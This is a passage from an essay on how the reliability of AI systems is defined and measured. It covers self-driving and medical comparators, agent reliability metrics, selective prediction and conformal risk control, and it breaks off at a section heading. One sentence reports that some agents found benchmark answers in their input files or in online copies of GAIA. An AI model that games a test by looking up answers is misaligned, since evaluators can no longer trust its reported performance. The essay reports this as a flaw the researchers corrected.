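People also disagree about whether self-driving cars should be compared with a careful driver. In the comments on alyssavance's essay, ArthurB argues that the cars should have to match a rested, attentive driver. Douglas_Knight replies that they should be compared with the drivers they actually replace. Few of those drivers would be drunk if robotaxis replaced taxi drivers, but many would be if cheap robotaxis persuaded drunk people not to drive. Douglas_Knight's comparison is the right one for estimating how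 many crashes a robotaxi service would prevent. But it would be odd for a car's reliability to depend on how many people in its town drive drunk.

### Image changes that people tolerate

Human vision can define the conditions a machine vision model has to handle. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the model's either. A car's vision system should therefore recognise another car through frost whenever a person could.

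They measure the visible change to an image, $\Delta_v$, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is zero if people can't see the change or if the change improves the image. Otherwise it is 1 minus a standard score for how much visual information remains. They then define two requirements:

- **Correctness-preservation:** the model must be at least as accurate on changed images as on the originals, for all changes up to the point where people's accuracy drops.
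- **Prediction-preservation:** the model must keep its original answers as often across the range of changes that people tolerate as it does after tiny changes. This requirement can be tested without knowing the right answers.

To find the limits, Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 people images for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each one contained a car. With frost added, people's accuracy stayed steady up to a $\Delta_v$ of 0.84. On a second, lower-resolution set of images, the limit was only 0.61, so testers can't simply reuse a limit for a different camera.

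None of the 13 image classifiers tested met either requirement with 95% confidence, although some came close. Adding visual noise reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used model, from 99.53% to 99.08%. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) later compared models with people over the whole range of image damage, and again no model fully matched human accuracy and consistency.

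These requirements measure robustness, although Hu and colleagues call them reliability requirements. People determine which image changes count, while the model only has to match its own performance on unchanged images. In one of the paper's examples, ResNet50 gets one image in three right both before and after changes in brightness, so it satisfies correctness-preservation. A buyer would need a separate limit on failures in good conditions.

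The short viewing time also affects the standard. Hu and colleagues limited it to make the comparison between people and machines fair, but a driver can often look at the road for longer. With more time, people might tolerate more frost, and the models would then have to tolerate more to meet the standard.

*Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025) gives a more general definition in AMLAS-r, an extension of the AMLAS safety guidance. The definition requires performance to stay "reasonably unaffected" by changes in the operating environment. This could cover more than images, but someone still has to decide how much of a drop is reasonable.

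### Which people, and which patients

Hatherley argues that there may be no single answer to whether a person or a model is more reliable. The comparison could cover the whole population, a local community, a protected group or people with a particular disease, and each could give a different result. Hatherley raises this as a problem for the view that doctors should defer to a model whenever it is more reliable than they are.

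Suppose that D's failures are concentrated in one group, which makes up 10% of patients:

| Failures per 1,000 cases | D | Doctors in general | One specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| The 10% group | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| Everyone else | 4 | 8 | 3 |

D is more reliable than doctors in general, but less reliable than the specialist. For patients in the 10% group, D is three times worse than an ordinary doctor.

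The decision being made often gives a reason to prefer one level of comparison over the others, although Hatherley sees no obvious reason to. A hospital where the specialist can see every patient should compare D with the specialist. A hospital with only ordinary doctors could send the 10% group to them and use D for everyone else, which would reduce failures to 4.4 per 1,000, fewer than with either D or the doctors alone.

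This works only if the hospital knows which group D does badly on, and small groups are hard to test. A group with 10% of the women in the Swedish trial would have had about 18 interval cancers in total. Even if these were split equally between screening with and without AI, the true rate with AI could be two and a half times the rate without it. A regulator can require a comparison for every group that matters, but many of the results will be inconclusive.

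### How reliable people are

According to alyssavance, "as good as a person" is an extremely demanding standard when failures are catastrophic. If US drivers make 100 decisions per mile, one death per 100 million miles is one fatal mistake in 10 billion decisions. If a cosmetic surgeon has 200 chances to kill a healthy patient during an operation, one death per 300,000 operations is one fatal mistake in 60 million chances. By comparison, alyssavance cites a text-generating model that failed about 3 times in 100,000, which was a very good result in 2022.

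The comparison exaggerates the gap, as several commenters noticed. ArthurB points out that drivers can correct most bad decisions with another decision, so few of the 100 could be fatal. If only one decision per mile could be fatal, the failure rate per decision would be a hundred times higher, with the same number of deaths. Deaths per mile or per operation are better to compare because they don't depend on how anyone counts decisions.

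People's reliability also depends on the help they get. Engineers have spent a century making roads and cars more forgiving of drivers' mistakes, and surgery used to be far deadlier. A commenter called Unnamed concludes that the reliability of surgery isn't inherent to surgeons. JBlack replies that this doesn't matter if people can use the tools and training and AI can't, because people are still the more reliable choice. That seems right for deciding who should operate today, and it also means the fair comparison is between whole practices, including their safeguards.

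Those safeguards may work less well for a model. Another commenter, dadadarren, notes that people have designed everyday jobs around the mistakes that people make. Suppose D and a group of doctors both fail on 6 cases in 1,000. If colleagues catch five of the doctors' six failures but only one of D's, five of D's failures reach patients, compared with one of the doctors'. Hatherley adds that human experts can answer questions about their advice and usually affect fewer decisions than a model, whose errors can spread across many hospitals. Unlike a test of D on its own, a trial like the Swedish one partly deals with this, because it counts the cancers that the whole practice missed.

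### When current practice is poor or changes

If doctors fail on 40 cases in 100, B counts as reliable again, so the objection to weak comparators applies to people as well as to earlier models. A practice can also be normal without being good enough. In January 2026, the British government set a target of cutting deaths and serious injuries on the roads by 65% by 2035, so it evidently doesn't consider current driving adequate.

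One reply is to compare a model with people who do the job well, as the British standard does. This helps when good practice exists but not everyone follows it, though not when even the best doctors often miss a disease. An absolute limit like the one in the Swedish trial works in that case if it is strict enough.

Current practice also changes when people adopt a model. Once AI-supported screening is routine, a new version that only has to match current practice is compared with its predecessor, and small losses can add up again. Regulators could keep the original double reading as the comparator, but after a few years it may be hard to find radiologists who still work that way. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can test updated software on them against the known outcomes. Every version would then get the same test, although it wouldn't measure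 how radiologists would respond to the new version's advice.

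## Reliable as failing in consistent, predictable and limited ways

Two models with the same failure rate can be very different to work with. Suppose one model misreads only smudged prescriptions, which make up 5% of the total, while another misreads a random 5%. A pharmacist could read the smudged prescriptions and leave the rest to the first model, but would have to check everything the second model read. Some researchers therefore define reliability at least partly by how a model fails.

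In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) develop this view for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as web browsers and databases. They ask whether an agent behaves the same way each time (consistency), copes with changed conditions (robustness), can predict when it is likely to fail (predictability) and does only limited harm when it fails (safety). They chose these four dimensions because the same concerns recur in the standards for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and other dangerous machinery. In *New Paper*, a post about the first draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish reliability, which concerns the nature of failures, from accuracy, which concerns their rate.

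### Earlier studies

Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, had already measured several such properties together. They tested more than 500 image classifiers on three tasks: recognising animals, detecting cancer and identifying land use from satellite images. They scored each classifier from 0 to 1 on five properties:

- accuracy on new images similar to the training images
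- the share of that accuracy that survives a natural change, such as images from a different hospital
- the share that survives deliberate tampering
- calibration
- the ability to flag images unlike anything in the training data

A classifier's score on one property was a poor predictor of its scores on the others, accounting for less than a fifth of the variation for most pairs of properties. The clearest exception was that classifiers more robust to natural changes also tended to be better calibrated. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that funded the study, concludes that regulators should not rely on a single test of reliability and should decide which properties matter for each use.

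Some training methods improved several properties at once. Corso and colleagues averaged the five scores into a "holistic reliability" score. Compared with the best ordinary classifiers, the best classifiers pre-trained on other images scored about 0.08 higher, and the best combinations of several classifiers scored about 0.12 higher. Pre-training helped less on the cancer task, mainly because the pre-trained classifiers were easy to fool by tampering.

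*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) found that language models did better on questions that people found easy, but that the larger and more heavily trained models still made mistakes on them. So there was no level of difficulty below which people could safely stop checking the answers. Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* describes this as a mismatch between the models' performance and people's sense of how hard a task is.

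According to *Scaled-up Instructable Model Become Less Reliable*, a short summary of the paper, early models often avoided questions, while later ones much more often gave wrong answers that sounded sensible. Suppose an old model gets 40 questions in 100 right, declines 40 and gets 20 wrong, while its successor gets 60 right, declines 5 and gets 35 wrong. The successor is more helpful to someone who checks every answer, but someone who checks none will accept 35 wrong answers instead of 20.

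Zhou and colleagues later collected examples of the same problems in models released in 2024, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These anecdotes show that the problems persisted, but not how common they were.

### Twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues measure their four dimensions with twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

Consistency has four metrics. The most important is outcome consistency, which measures whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If a share $p$ of its attempts at a task succeed, its score for that task is

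$$(2p - 1)^2,$$

and its outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and 0 if half succeed. An airline agent that handles a refund request correctly in three attempts out of five scores only 0.04 on that task.

This measure distinguishes between agents that have the same accuracy. An agent that always succeeds on 60 tasks in 100 and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task scores 0.04 in the long run. But with only five attempts per task, the second agent would average about 0.23, because some tasks would turn out the same way every time by chance.

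Two more metrics compare an agent's successful attempts, one by how often it takes each type of action and the other by the order of its actions. If a coding agent reads a file, edits it and runs a test in one attempt, then edits, reads and tests in another, it scores 1 on the first metric and 0.33 on the second. The fourth metric, resource consistency, falls as costs, running times and similar quantities vary more between attempts.

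Robustness has three metrics, all with the same formula:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy in changed conditions}}{\text{accuracy in normal conditions}},\ 1\right).$$

The changed conditions are faults in the agent's tools, changes to the format of its data and tools, and rewordings of its instructions.

Predictability depends on how confident the agent says it is after each task. Calibration compares its stated confidence with its success rate. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. A perfectly calibrated agent may still report the same confidence on every task, which can't help anyone decide which results to check. The third metric is based on the Brier score and reflects both qualities. If $c$ is the agent's confidence on a task, and $y$ is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if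 it failed, the metric is

$$1 - \text{average of } (c - y)^2 \text{ over all tasks}.$$

Safety has two metrics. Compliance is the share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rules, such as a rule to check a customer's identity. Harm severity covers only the tasks with violations. It gives the worst violation in each task a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and subtracts the average weight from 1, so a higher score means milder violations. The overall safety score is

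$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}.$$

#### The overall score

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources. Robustness is the average of its three metrics, and predictability is the Brier-based score alone. Users can change the weights or leave out a metric that doesn't suit their purpose. For example, a consistency metric may not suit a brainstorming tool, which should not produce the same ideas every time.

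Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because good scores on other measures could hide rare disasters. They treat any decline in safety as a separate reason for concern, whatever the overall score.

The safety score can also hide disasters because it is itself an average. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks. The weights make the worst violations only four times as bad as the mildest, although a deleted database could cost thousands of times as much as a small refund mistake. A buyer therefore needs to know how often violations of each severity occur.

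### How the researchers tested 15 models

The final version of the study by Rabanser and colleagues tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study uses 26 of its airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

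Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the models' deliberate randomness to zero where they could, so results may vary more in ordinary use. They also tested five rewordings of each task, including some with typos and abbreviations, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used GPT-4o to judge whether agents had broken any rules.

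To test robustness to faults, the researchers introduced errors such as timeouts into 20% of the agents' tool calls. This test may have been quite easy, because in the paper's pseudocode the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the tests worked this way, agents would have seen an error in only about 2% of calls.

The final version also corrects two problems with the first draft, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The original formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task without a unanimous result, so the draft's consistency scores aren't comparable with the final ones. Some agents could find GAIA's answers in their input files or in online copies of the benchmark. The researchers removed the answers from the files and blocked common copies.

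### Results

Accuracy improved much faster than reliability. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents in the tracker's 2026 results, averaged over both benchmarks.

| Metric | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency of action types | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Consistency of action order | 0.58 | 0.78 |
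| Resource consistency | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to format changes | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Brier-based score | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Harm severity (higher is milder) | 0.39 | 0.88 |

#### Consistency

Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They chose similar types of action each time but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Consistency also depended on the kind of work. On Princeton University's *Agent* page, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, has a consistency score of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other.

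#### Robustness

Most agents handled faults and format changes well, but rewording the instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that misunderstandings do less damage on τ-bench because an airline agent has only a few possible actions. On GAIA, an agent that misreads a question can start an entirely different web search.

#### Predictability

Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, especially Anthropic's. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, was even underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. The most accurate agent in the table's data succeeded on 80% of tasks but scored only 0.54 for discrimination, barely better than guessing, so its confidence was little help in identifying the tasks it failed.

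Errors in a benchmark can make agents look less predictable than they are. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and correct appears overconfident. Removing 24 flawed tasks from τ-bench raised predictability scores.

#### Safety

Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violations were incorrect charges or refunds. These results depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and the researchers want to check such judgements against human ones.

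#### What has changed since the earlier studies

The 2026 results suggest that language models have improved on some of the weaknesses that Zhou and colleagues found. Their stated confidence is closer to their success rate, and the newest ones are somewhat less sensitive to rewording. But users still can't rely on a model to indicate which tasks it will fail. The newest model in the tests came out in May 2026, so later models may differ.

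#### How separate reliability is from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues' overall score correlates strongly with accuracy, at about 0.92 across the 15 agents, although they describe their metrics as independent of accuracy. Most of this correlation comes from predictability, which correlates with accuracy at 0.93, compared with about 0.5 for consistency and 0.3 for robustness.

Under the Brier formula, an agent that always reports 100% confidence loses nothing on its successes and a full point on each failure, so its score equals its accuracy. Many of the agents were overconfident, especially on τ-bench, so the more accurate ones got better predictability scores even if they were no better at recognising their failures.

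Rates of improvement in reliability and accuracy are also hard to compare because the two are measured on different scales. The least accurate agent already scored 0.69 for reliability, which left less room to improve than its accuracy of 16.7%. The evidence that discrimination barely improved on GAIA is more useful to a buyer than a comparison of the two overall trends.

### Poor models with high scores

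Several of these metrics give high scores to very poor agents. An agent that fails every task has perfect outcome consistency. If it also reports zero confidence every time, it gets a perfect Brier-based score. It can get a perfect safety score by doing nothing, since it then breaks no rules. Its robustness is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

When robustness is measured against an agent's own normal performance, an agent that only sometimes succeeds can get a perfect score. An agent with 20% accuracy in both normal and changed conditions scores 1, while one whose accuracy falls from 99% to 95% scores 0.96, even though the first fails sixteen times as often in the changed conditions. Poor normal performance is easy to match, and the same problem arises when a model is judged by whether it beats a poor predecessor.

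This also happens with real models. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.2* pages give these results for τ-bench:

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Claude 3 Haiku was about as consistent as GPT-5.2 and more robust, although it succeeded on only a third as many tasks. It lost the most points on predictability. If it had identified exactly which tasks it had failed, its overall score would have been 0.91, well above GPT-5.2's, without any change in accuracy.

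Including accuracy in the average helps, but not much. A classifier that ignores the image and always answers "no cancer" with 50% confidence would get 0.8 on Corso and colleagues' holistic reliability score if half the images in every test set showed cancer. It would get 0.5 for accuracy, 0.5 for spotting unfamiliar images and 1 for calibration. It would also get 1 for each kind of robustness, since no change to an image can affect its answer.

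Model A, which fails on 40 cases in 100, could also score well. Suppose it always gives the same answer to the same case, at the same cost and by the same steps, and changed conditions make no difference. Its overall reliability would then be 0.87, as high as the best agent in the table, even if it reported complete certainty every time. If it instead identified every failure, it would score 1.

A hospital could make good use of a version of A that recognised all its failures. Doctors would take the 40 cases it flagged, so none of its failures would reach patients. But an agent that failed every case and flagged them all would save the doctors no work, and it would get the same score because the score doesn't measure how much useful work an agent does.

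#### The authors' reply

Rabanser and colleagues intend their metrics to be separate from capability. They argue that a less capable system can be highly reliable under the conditions it is meant for, and they want developers to publish reliability scores alongside accuracy. They describe the metrics as a practical way to measure agents' behaviour rather than a new definition of reliability, partly because they doubt engineers' definition can yet apply to agents.

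This is a good answer if the buyer sees both figures, because a buyer who knows that an agent has 20.5% accuracy is unlikely to be misled by its robustness score. But it also means that a high score isn't enough to call a model reliable in the ordinary sense. Someone told only that an agent had a reliability of 0.91 would probably not guess that it fails on four tasks in five.

#### When consistency helps

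Consistent failures are easier to manage if people know where they occur. People can then keep those cases away from the model, and developers can work on the cause. Consistency also matters for fairness. For example, two customers in the same situation should get the same refund.

If nobody knows where a model fails, random failures can be easier to deal with than consistent ones. Suppose a model has an independent 10% chance of failing each time it attempts a yes-or-no question. Taking the majority answer from three attempts would cut the failure rate to 2.8%. If the model always failed on the same 10% of questions, repeating them would make no difference. Voting works less well for an agent whose actions take effect immediately, such as one that sends payments.

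### Setting minimum scores

These metrics define reliability only once someone sets minimum scores. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set them before moving an agent from a trial into regular use, and set higher ones for agents that act without human review. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks might be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own. They don't propose specific minimums. Corso and colleagues don't either, because tolerable failure rates vary so much between fields.

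Requiring a minimum accuracy would exclude agents that always fail. Another option is to report the share of tasks on which every repeated attempt succeeds, as Pan and colleagues recommend. This measure depends on both accuracy and consistency. With five attempts per task, an agent that always fails scores zero, and one that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks scores 60%. An agent with a 60% chance of success on each attempt at every task scores about 8%.

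Pan and colleagues also add two dimensions to the original four. Recoverability is whether people or other systems can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and governability is whether they can audit and constrain the system's decisions over time. Recoverability matters especially for agents that act on the world, because a wrong booking is much less serious if the airline can cancel it.

Models C and D both meet a failure limit of 1%, so which is better to use could depend on how they fail. Suppose C fails in five of every 1,000 cases, all with full confidence, while D fails in six, five of them with low confidence. If doctors check the low-confidence cases and correct the failures, only one of D's failures per 1,000 cases reaches a patient, compared with five of C's.

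## Reliable on the individual case

A patient wants to know whether a model read their scan correctly, and a failure rate gives only a rough idea. D fails on 6 cases in 1,000, but a doctor who sees only its answers can't tell which ones are wrong. Some researchers therefore look for reliability case by case. They think people should have good grounds for relying on each answer a model gives, and that the model should decline to answer when those grounds are missing.

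In *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, Schulam and Saria (2019) give two reasons why a low average error isn't enough. A model can still make large errors on particular kinds of input, and the average may not hold when the model is used on cases that differ from those it was tested on.

A model's answer on a single case is either right or wrong, but nobody can tell which without already knowing the right answer. People therefore have to judge the answer by how the model does on some group of cases that includes this one, and much of the disagreement is about which group to use.

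### Reliable learning

Kalai, Kanade and Mansour turned this idea into a mathematical definition in *Reliable Agnostic Learning*. Their definition covers questions with two possible answers, +1 and −1, such as whether a scan shows cancer. It comes in three versions:

- A positive reliable classifier almost never gives a false positive. This suits a spam filter, because losing a real email is worse than seeing a junk one.
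- A negative reliable classifier almost never gives a false negative. Kanade and Thaler (2014), in *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning*, give the example of detecting failures in an electricity network.
- A fully reliable classifier almost never makes either error, but it may answer "?" instead of +1 or −1.

A learner is a program that takes labelled examples and produces a classifier $h$. To count as a fully reliable learner, it must satisfy two conditions with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the distribution of cases:

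$$\Pr[h(x) = -y] \le \varepsilon, \qquad \Pr[h(x) = \,?\,] \le \text{opt}_? + \varepsilon.$$

Here $y$ is the right answer, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small numbers that the user chooses. The comparator is the best error-free classifier that can be built from a chosen class of rules, and $\text{opt}_?$ is how often it answers "?". A positive reliable learner similarly guarantees a false positive rate of at most $\varepsilon$ and a false negative rate at most $\varepsilon$ above that of the best rule with no false positives.

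Suppose the class contains every rule that applies a single cut-off to a risk score. Everyone who scores above 70 has cancer, nobody who scores below 30 does, and some of the 30% of patients in between do. A cut-off of 70 gives no false positives, and a cut-off of 30 gives no false negatives. The best error-free classifier outputs their shared prediction when both rules agree and "?" for scores in between. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, a fully reliable learner may misclassify up to 1% of patients and output "?" for up to 31%.

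Kalai and colleagues build their learner in the same way, by training a positive reliable and a negative reliable classifier and answering only where the two agree. The learner gives a wrong +1 only if the positive reliable classifier makes a false positive, which it almost never does, and a wrong −1 only if the negative reliable classifier makes an equally rare false negative. They prove that if a program can efficiently learn to match the accuracy of the best rule in a class, it can also learn reliably from that class. Kanade and Thaler found the first evidence that full reliability may be easier to learn than accuracy.

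The guarantee is weaker than it looks for someone relying on a particular answer, because $\varepsilon$ limits wrong answers as a share of all cases, including those the classifier doesn't answer. If a classifier answers only 2% of cases, an $\varepsilon$ of 1% would allow half of its answers to be wrong.

How often the learner may answer "?" also depends on the class of rules. If healthy and sick patients can have any score, no useful cut-off is free of errors, and a learner that always answers "?" meets the definition. For such cases, Kalai and colleagues offer a tolerant version of the definition. The user sets permitted rates of false positives and false negatives, and the learner must come close to the best accuracy possible within those rates.

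### Trading coverage for accuracy

Selective prediction deals with the first weakness by measuring errors only among the cases a model answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes such a system as a model $f$ plus a selector $g$, where $g(x)$ is 1 if the system answers case $x$ and 0 if it abstains. Its two main measures are

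$$\text{coverage} = \Pr(g(x)=1), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \mathbb{E}[\,\ell(f(x),y) \mid g(x)=1\,].$$

If the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the selective risk is the failure rate among answered cases. The selector usually lets the model answer when an uncertainty score is below some threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces coverage and, if the score predicts failures well, reduces the selective risk too.

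Gao, Wang and colleagues (2018) give a hypothetical example in *PANDA*. A model that classifies CT scans with 90% accuracy is no use to a clinic that requires 95%. But if it were 99% accurate on an identifiable half of the scans, it could read that half and leave the rest to radiologists. For 1,000 scans, the figures would be:

| | Scans | Model's failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers | 500 | 5 | 1% |
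| Model abstains | 500 | 95 | 19% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The gain comes entirely from the selector. If the selector chose scans at random, the model would fail on about 50 of the 500 it answered, the same failure rate as before.

Whether patients benefit depends on how well radiologists read the other half. Suppose they would fail on 20 of the 1,000 scans if they read them all. If those failures were evenly spread, they would fail on 10 of their 500 scans, and the model's 5 failures would bring the total to 15. But scans that are hard for the model may be hard for people too. If all 20 of the radiologists' failures were in their half, the total would be 25. The clinic would have halved the radiologists' reading, but with five more failures than if they had read every scan.

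The selector can use information other than the model's own confidence. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (Hanad, Acheli and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts organisations' cybersecurity scores. The model tends to do worse on organisations with low scores, which also tend to have fewer relevant security checks. The researchers therefore use the set of checks that apply to identify predictions likely to be unstable.

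Testers can check a selective risk like any other failure rate, but only answered cases count, so at 50% coverage they need twice as many scans. They should choose the threshold on separate data, because the best of many thresholds may look good by luck.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control offers a way to choose a threshold that keeps the average loss below a limit. A standard example is a model that outlines tumours, where the loss is the share of a tumour's pixels that the model misses. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) sets out the procedure, which in essence is:

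1. Take a trained model that estimates, for each pixel, the probability that it belongs to a tumour. Mark every pixel whose probability is at least $\tau$.
2. Collect $n$ labelled scans that the model didn't train on. For each scan $i$ and each possible threshold, calculate the loss $L_i(\tau)$.
3. Choose the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{L_1(\tau) + \dots + L_n(\tau) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

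where $\alpha$ is the limit on the average loss and $B$ is the largest possible loss, which here is 1.

With 99 scans and a limit of 10%, the losses can total at most 9, so the model can miss at most about 9.1% of a tumour on average in those scans. With 999 scans, the maximum average rises to about 9.9%.

The extra $B$ stands in for the new scan's loss. If we knew that loss, we could choose the threshold so that the average of all $n+1$ losses was at most $\alpha$. The new scan is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss would be that average. Since we don't know its loss, the procedure assumes it is $B$, the largest possible value, which can only make the threshold more conservative.

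*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) tested this on images of gut polyps, using 1,000 to choose the threshold and 781 to check it. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 9.87%, just under the 10% limit.

The argument relies on exchangeability, which means that the order of the scans carries no information. A new scanner or a change in the patients could break this assumption. The loss also has to be bounded, and marking more pixels must never increase it. Missed tumour meets this second condition, but the share of marked pixels that are healthy does not, because it can rise or fall as more pixels are marked. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to losses of that kind.

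A model could meet any limit on missed tumour by marking the whole image, so the guarantee also needs a measure of usefulness. In *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), three versions of a model for marking polyps all kept the share of polyp missed at the target level, but a new training method cut the false positive rate by 23–42% on average.

#### Why the guarantee is only an average

A model that outlined 90 tumours perfectly and missed 10 completely would have an average loss of 10%. It would meet the limit, so meeting the limit doesn't ensure that the model works for each patient. The guarantee also holds only on average over the scans used to choose the threshold. In the polyp test, the loss varied between splits with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must have exceeded 10% in many of them.

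More data can't turn this into an exact guarantee for each patient, because such guarantees are impossible without assumptions about the distribution of cases, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. Roughly, the new patient's exact combination of features may never have occurred before, so the data can't rule out that the model behaves differently for that patient.

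Researchers have looked for guarantees that fall between an average over all cases and a promise about each one. A hospital could choose a separate threshold for each age group, so that the guarantee holds on average within each group, but it would need enough scans from every group. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists other compromises, including approximate guarantees for cases close to the new one. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) proposes limiting a model's confidence in its answer about a video to what that video can support.

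### Auditing a single prediction

Schulam and Saria give each prediction an uncertainty score without changing how the model was trained. They estimate how much the prediction would change if the model had learned from slightly different data. The direct way to do this is the bootstrap, which involves repeatedly drawing a new training set at random from the old one, so that some examples appear more than once and others not at all, and retraining the model on each new set.

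Retraining a large model many times is expensive, so their method, resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE), estimates the result. If $\hat\theta$ stands for the model's fitted settings and $w_i$ is the number of times example $i$ appears in the new training set, the new settings would be roughly

$$\theta^* \approx \hat\theta - H^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i - 1)\,\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ describes how the loss on example $i$ changes with the settings, and $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss curves around those settings. RUE repeats this for many random training sets, makes a prediction with each set of altered settings and measures how much the predictions vary. If the altered models predicted a hospital stay of between 4.9 and 5.1 days for one patient and between 2 and 11 days for another, a doctor would know to be careful with the second prediction.

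Schulam and Saria show that the RUE score reflects two older criteria for trusting a prediction. The training data should contain similar cases, and the model should have done well on them. RUE measures similarity by how the model treats the cases, not by the raw distance between their features. In Schulam and Saria's experiments, it detected inaccurate predictions better than earlier tools that work on a finished model.

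But low disagreement doesn't guarantee a right answer. If the training labels share a mistake, every altered model may repeat it. Verma's *A Relativistic Perspective of Uncertainty in Machine Learning* describes a group of models trained on handwritten digits that might all confidently identify a picture of a shirt as a 3.

A language model's confidence isn't a dependable guide either. The tests by Rabanser and colleagues and by Sheng and Lu showed that it predicts errors better on some tasks than on others, so a confidence threshold that works for one kind of task needs retesting before use on another.

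### Which cases count as similar

Reliabilist philosophers face a version of the same problem. They hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) asks which uses of the process should count toward its reliability when the process is believing a model's output.

Almost no model is reliable if every possible input counts. Many possible images are just static, and an image classifier will usually label them anyway. Classifiers can also fail on realistic images. Buijsman cites a study in which a classifier recognised a school bus in its usual position but mistook an overturned one for a snowplow, and got 97% of possible vehicle poses wrong. Yet people can surely form justified beliefs by using a model on the kinds of input it handles well. Buijsman concludes that reliability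 depends on how the model performs over a smaller range of inputs.

One could instead count every case but define the process more narrowly, for example as "believing the classifier about upright buses". Buijsman replies that a user who simply accepts the output does the same thing whatever the image shows, so under most theories of how to classify belief-forming processes there is no reason to separate upright buses from overturned ones. Another theory divides cases wherever the success rate changes, but then the division continues until each group contains only right answers or only wrong ones. Someone who adds numbers when they should multiply them gets 2 × 2 right, so on this theory they would have a perfectly reliable method for that one problem.

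Buijsman's own range of cases restricts both the answer and the input. If a model says an image shows a hammer, the relevant cases are those where it says "hammer" or should have said it, and where the image differs from the actual one in small, plausible ways. The range has to be reasonably large, and it must not be chosen by looking for cases where the model succeeds. The model's success must also not be accidental.

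Buijsman applies this to software that guessed people's gender from photographs. It was about 99% accurate for white men but only 65.3% for the worst-affected group. A user could be justified in believing its answer about a white man but not its answer about someone from that group.

This seems right, but it doesn't settle how similar the cases have to be. If D's failures are concentrated in one group, as in the earlier comparison with doctors, a patient from that group should care more about its rate of 24 in 1,000 than about the overall rate of 6 in 1,000. But the patient may also be over 80 and have a rare blood disorder. Each detail makes the comparison more relevant but leaves fewer cases to compare. If only one patient in 1,000 shared these details, finding 299 of them to test a 1% limit would mean screening about 300,000 patients.

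#### Right for the wrong reason

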